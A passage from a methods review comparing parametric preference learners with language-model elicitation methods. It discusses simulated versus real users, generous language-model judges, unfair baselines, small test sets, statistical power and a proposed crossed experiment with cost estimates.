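Language models are also too generous as judges. GPT-5.1 rated the τ-bench agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with at most five options, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's pass-or-fail check successful, so the check did not replace human judgment either. The tests of CAPE and of GOOD's later version relied largely on language-model judges, so their absolute scores may be too high. Comparisons between methods are distorted only if the judge is more generous to some methods than to others.

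### What simulation does well

Simulated users are much cheaper than real ones. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used an AI assistant for maths tutoring or to write a document. Each conversation with a person cost $5.33 for maths and $6.50 for writing, compared with about 10 cents for their best simulators. An experimenter can also test a new learner on exactly the same simulated users, or test every combination of a learner's five parts, which would take far too many real participants.

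Human ratings are an imperfect standard for simulators because people often disagree. When two people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, their ratings differed in 78.5% of cases, and 41.9% of the pairs differed by more than one point out of ten. This disagreement limits how closely a simulator can be expected to match an individual's rating.

Average ratings are more predictable than individual ones. Dou and colleagues compared ratings from simulated and real conversations across 27 combinations of assistant and task type. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and real ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of each user, including message length and feedback style, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

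These correlations may be higher than a new experiment would find. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the person's real conversation, so the method needs conversations with real people before it can simulate them. The profile could also reflect how good the assistant was, since someone with a confusing tutor will ask for more clarification. For writing, people rated all the assistants about equally except two weak ones, and recognising those two is easier than ranking assistants of similar quality.

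*Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (Zhang and Balog, 2020) reported a high correlation between simulated and human assessments of three conversational recommenders. With only three systems, a random ranking would match the human ranking one time in six.

Preference-learning results obtained with simulated users do not always hold for real users. In the mushroom task, the same kind of query did best with both simulated users and people, but in the flight task the exact Bayesian learner lost its lead when real travellers made the choices. The mushroom result probably carried over partly because the participants used weights and features that matched the learner's assumptions.

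### Checks that make a simulated result more credible

Experimenters can catch the crudest leaks by searching the transcripts for the target's name. To test for leaks through details, they can have the simulated user reply "I don't mind" to anything outside a short list of wishes fixed in advance, then see whether the ranking of methods changes. They can also score every method before the first question, to measure how much each one gains from the conversation.

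Experimenters can also check a result by having several language models play the user, including at least one unrelated to the learner's own. Zhou and colleagues think agreement between simulators justifies more confidence but does not replace testing with people. When the simulated users are programs with known weights, they need to vary too, with some making mistakes and others having preferences outside the learner's hypothesis space.

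The simulator also needs testing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (2024) sets five tasks that reveal differences from real users, and describes passing them as necessary but not sufficient. *ConvApparel* (2026) adds a deliberately frustrating assistant, according to a summary on the website Note. Simulators built from data on real conversations changed their behaviour realistically with this assistant, although they still differed from people in other ways. A similar test for a preference learner would be to have it ask useless questions. If its recommendations still improve, the simulated user is giving information that the questions did not ask for.

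Prompting a simulator to act more human can backfire. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to correct the differences they had found between its behaviour and people's. Some features of its behaviour moved closer to people's, but its overall index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend improving a simulator on one set of human conversations and testing it on another.

They also recommend repeating a smaller part of the experiment with people, covering every domain and both easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the systems rank in the same order. In a comparison of preference learners, the repeated part should include the cases where one method had its largest lead in simulation, because a shared association or a leaked detail could matter most there.

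## Baselines, test sets and sample sizes

Even with realistic users, a comparison can mislead if the baselines are weak or get less information than the method being tested, or if there are too few people or test questions. The table lists the baselines, the information they received, and the numbers of people and test questions for eight of the main studies. A parametric learner counts as fitted only if a program used the user's choices to update weights on features.

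| Study | Task | Parametric learner fitted? | Who supplied its features or goals | Same predictor for all methods? | Users | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | News, moral judgement, email | No | – | Yes, GPT-4 | 388 people, 19–31 per method and domain | 16, 28 or 54 items, the same for everyone |
| Handa and colleagues | News | Yes | GPT-4 | No, either fitted weights or GPT-4 | 39–48 people per condition | 15 pairs, the same for everyone |
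| Arcanjo and colleagues | Travel, cars, beer, credit cards | Yes | Survey designers | Yes, except for the LM that predicts directly | Recorded choices of 100 people per dataset | Three held-out choices in each of five random orders |
| Qiu and colleagues | Flights, hotels, shopping | Yes, except in shopping | The researchers, who also built the simulated users | No | 624 simulated flight users; 500 people | 100 new sets of three flights for simulated users |
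| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Mazes, household tasks | No, a planner compared listed goals | The researchers | No | A program; 100 people as raters | 30 mazes, 25 household problems |
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | Online shopping | No | – | Yes | GPT-4 as the customer in 150 tasks | One target among ten products per task |
| Ghose and colleagues | Cooking | No | The researchers, when the recipes were known | No | A program in 967 runs; three people | 30 recipes |
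| Ma and colleagues | Groceries, household robot, coding | No | – | No | An LM playing ten shoppers, ten robot users and the users in 15 coding tasks | Rubrics, scored mostly by an LM |

Only three of the eight studies fitted a parametric learner, and Handa and colleagues' learner used topics written by GPT-4. Only Arcanjo and colleagues, and Qiu and colleagues in the part of their study with 500 participants, tested features chosen by people on real people's choices. In both cases, the options were fixed in advance, so the parametric learner could not select its own questions. No study in the table tests a complete parametric learner, with its own features and questions, against a complete LM elicitation method on real users.

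### Baselines that favour one side

Piriyakulkij et al. and Ma et al. compared their methods only with language models prompted in other ways. This favours the new methods, because a plain prompt is often easy to beat, and it gives no information about parametric learners. A baseline without a language model would have been easy to add to the shopping task, because WebShop lists product attributes and a program could have asked about whichever attribute split the remaining products most evenly.

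The choice of score can also put a baseline at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues had a language model rate how easily a reader could trace each action to the agent's beliefs about the user's goals. Unlike GOOD, their two baselines do not record such beliefs, and the rubric explicitly penalises this. They acknowledge that this scoring design makes a large gap inevitable. A high score is evidence that GOOD's reasoning is visible, but not that GOOD understands users better.

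A Bayesian learner that is given the true hypothesis space has an unfair advantage in the other direction. The flight task is one example, and *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* contains two more. Its Bayesian learner for film recommendation has the same eight weights as the benchmark's users, and its estimates are mapped into the benchmark's range. Its learner for a logic-circuit puzzle starts with a list of every solution the available parts allow. This is reasonable for finding the best possible score, but it overstates how well a parametric learner would do in a real shop.

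Tsvilodub and colleagues go further and treat the Bayesian learner's recommendations as the correct answers. Their main score, "Bayes accuracy", is the share of a model's recommendations that match the exact learner's, although they also define a score based on the user's true choice. The two scores can conflict when some of the user's choices are random. If an odd choice misled the exact learner, a model that ignored it and correctly predicted what the user wanted would lose points on Bayes accuracy. The score suits their purpose of testing whether a network has learned Bayes' rule, but it doesn't measure how well each method would serve a user.

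Some methods also lose because they have less information. In the cooking task, for example, GOOD did not use the person's actions, while BALI used both actions and words. Withholding information can show how much it helps, as when Ghose and colleagues tested a version that used only the person's actions. But it makes comparisons between inference methods unreliable, because the method with more information can win even if its inference is worse. Arcanjo and colleagues make such differences easy to check by listing whether each method uses earlier users' choices and whether it uses the new user's profile.

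### Test questions that resemble the training questions

A learner has an advantage if the test resembles the questions it has already asked. OPEN had this advantage because its questions and its test both used pairs of articles. Li and colleagues' news test was more like the labelling baselines than the open-ended questions, so its format probably put the open-ended method at a disadvantage. That method still did best, which makes the result more convincing.

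A fairer test would use both formats, or a task that resembles neither, such as choosing three articles from a front page of twelve. The researchers could then report whether the ranking of methods depends on the format.

### What a small test set can show

Li and colleagues kept their test sets small so that every participant could label every item, which makes the participants' results comparable.

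But a result based on a few items may not hold for others. Suppose one method's advantage over another varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 15 pairs, the average advantage has a standard error of 15/√15 = 3.9 points as an estimate for news articles in general. Recruiting more people does not reduce this error, because they all see the same pairs. If each person received 15 pairs drawn at random from a pool of 300, the standard error from the choice of pairs would fall to about 0.9 points. Testing everyone on the same few pairs does not consistently favour either kind of learner, but it makes every result look more certain than it is.

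Researchers also wrote or selected many of the test items themselves. Li and colleagues wrote the moral scenarios to cover a range of philosophical positions and based the email addresses on a technical standard. This ensures variety, but people may rarely face some of these cases, which would make a method that is good at finding unusual exceptions look more useful than it is in practice.

Ghose and colleagues tested BALI in 967 runs, but used only 30 recipes, or about 32 runs per recipe. Runs with the same recipe share many steps, so they are not independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, the 967 runs contain about as much information as 235 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5, about as much as 58. Ghose and colleagues' statistical tests paired the methods run by run, which removes some of this correlation, but averaging the results for each recipe first would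 have been safer. Arcanjo and colleagues tested some choices more than once, because their five random orders give 15 test predictions for each Swissmetro traveller, who made only nine choices. Their significance tests avoid this problem by comparing methods across the 100 travellers.

Repeating a test on the same questions does not make up for having too few of them. Ma and colleagues report a perfect score for pairwise comparison with a standard deviation of zero, but this reflects only the variation across three runs on the same 30 multiple-choice questions. The 95% confidence interval for a perfect score on 30 questions extends down to a true accuracy of 88%.

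### One prompt, unequal computation and older models

Most of these studies tested one wording of each prompt. Handa and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature to zero, which makes its replies less random but doesn't show how it would have responded to another wording. If each method's accuracy varied across wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two methods tested with one prompt each would have a standard deviation of about 4 points from wording alone.

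This uncertainty probably works against the baseline, because researchers tend to spend more time improving the prompts for their own method. Ghose and colleagues used identical prompts for different language models, but this does not remove the problem. A fairer procedure would allow every method the same number of attempts at writing a prompt, choose among them using pilot data, and then test several wordings on new users.

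Comparing methods that use different amounts of computation favours the one that uses more. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' program chose from eight candidate questions, while the plain language model wrote only one. They describe their method's computation as high and the baseline's as medium, and argue that saving the user's effort justifies the difference. But some of the gain could come from having eight questions to choose from, rather than from the entropy formula. A better control would be a language model that writes eight questions and picks one itself, which Choudhury and colleagues included in their game of 20 Questions.

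The parametric learner can also require less computation. Handa and colleagues estimate that predicting with fitted weights takes orders of magnitude less computation than using a language model, though GPT-4 must first rate each article on the ten topics. Ma and colleagues plot each method's score against its average computation per round, which shows whether a better score required more computation.

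Finally, many of the language models are out of date, which biases the results against methods that rely entirely on a language model. Older models may also hold back hybrids, since a newer model might write a better list of topics for OPEN. Using newer models could therefore widen or narrow the gap between the two kinds of method.

Li and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-4o, on saved conversations, but this method can't show what questions GPT-4o would have asked or how people would have answered them. Arcanjo and colleagues saved every reply from their language model and plan to publish them so that others can reproduce the results after the model is no longer available.

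### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a learner guesses at random on 15 pairs of articles. Its expected accuracy is 50%, but its accuracy for any one person will vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 15) = 12.9 percentage points.

Averaging over many people reduces this variation. A study has 80% power if it would detect a real difference of a given size four times out of five. With separate groups and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

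n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation and d is the difference to be detected. For s = 12.9 points and d = 5 points, n is about 105. If the learners are right about 65% of the time, the variation is slightly smaller and n falls to about 96.

Handa and colleagues had about 40 people per condition. A study of that size has only a 41% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points in final accuracy, and the chance reaches 80% only when the true difference is about 8 points. An observed difference must be at least 5.7 points to be significant, so if the true difference were 5 points, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it.

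The figure of 105 is still optimistic, because it holds only if everyone is equally predictable. The table shows what happens if the learner's true accuracy also varies from person to person, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Test pairs per person | People per group, all equally predictable | People per group, predictability varies |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | 164 |
| 30 | 53 | 114 |
| Unlimited | – | 63 |

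Doubling the number of test pairs halves the required sample in the first case but reduces it by less than a third in the second. Testing three differences instead of one raises the required sample from 105 people per group to about 140, using the simplest correction for multiple tests.

OPEN's score, TIDA, may require even more people, because it subtracts a starting accuracy that also depends on 15 uncertain guesses. If the early and later guesses are unrelated, the subtraction doubles the variance and raises the requirement from 105 people per group to about 210. These figures do not apply directly to GATE, which scores probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. Moving a forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 changes GATE's score only slightly, so both the random variation and the differences between methods are smaller.

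Comparing two predictors on the same conversations takes far fewer people than testing them on separate groups, because the users and test questions are the same for both. Suppose the predictors disagree on 30% of the pairs, one is right 5 percentage points more often overall, and chance is the only source of variation. A study would then need about 63 people in total, compared with 210 in two separate groups. Arcanjo and colleagues used such paired comparisons and corrected for multiple tests.

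### A crossed experiment

A better experiment would vary three parts of the learner independently. In a news task, either an editor or a language model could write the list of topics. The learner could use either expected information gain or a language model to choose which pairs of articles to ask about, and either fitted weights or a language model to predict the user's choices. Combining these options gives eight designs. The same language model would word every question, so that the questions were equally readable in all groups.

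This design requires only four groups of participants, because both predictors can use the same conversations. Each group would have the same amount of time, including time spent waiting for questions. Participants would then see a random selection of articles from a large pool, with some questions about pairs of articles and some about single articles.

The experiment also needs users with preferences outside the topic list. Researchers could ask participants after the test what affected their choices. Someone who does not know the results could then check whether those reasons were on the list. Researchers could also include pairs that match on every listed topic but differ in length.

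Studies should report results separately for users whose preferences are not on the list. Suppose fitted weights are 5 points more accurate than a language model for users whose preferences are on the list, and 10 points less accurate for everyone else. If a third of users had unlisted preferences, the two methods would have the same average accuracy, even though their accuracy differed within both groups.

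Before collecting data, researchers should register the main score, the comparisons they will test, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants, and the exact prompts and model versions. Otherwise they can choose among final accuracy, improvement over time and several probability scores after seeing the results. If three scores were independent and the methods were equally good, there would be a 14% chance that at least one score showed a significant difference at the 5% level. Li and colleagues registered their experiments and analyses in advance.

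A full crossing of topic lists and question choosers need not be expensive for news. Each comparison can combine two of the four groups, so 53 people per group, or 212 in total, would be enough to detect a 5-point average difference if everyone were equally predictable. At the $12 an hour that Li and colleagues paid, 15-minute sessions would cost $636 in total, plus platform fees and computing.

Testing whether the parts affect each other takes more people. For example, expected information gain might help more with the editor's topics than with the language model's. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two improvements would take about 210 people per group, or 840 in total, and cost $2,520. The cost of real trials is a more serious obstacle for household robots, but researchers could test all the combinations in simulation and then repeat the most important ones with people.

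With a smaller budget, three groups would be the most useful:

- people who answer pairs chosen by expected information gain from an editor's topic list
- people who answer pairs chosen in the same way from a language model's list
- people who answer a language model's open-ended questions

Comparing the two groups that answer pairwise questions would show how much the source of the topics matters. In the open-ended group, a language model could either predict the test choices directly or translate the answers into comparisons for a fitted model, as in LILO. Testing both methods would show which predicts better from the same free text. This plan omits pairs chosen by a language model, which Handa and colleagues have already tested.

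If there is money for only two groups, the study should keep the group with the editor's topics and the group with open-ended questions. Fitted weights would make the predictions for the first group, and a language model would make them for the second. This would compare the complete parametric method with the complete language-model method, which none of the eight studies did directly on real users.
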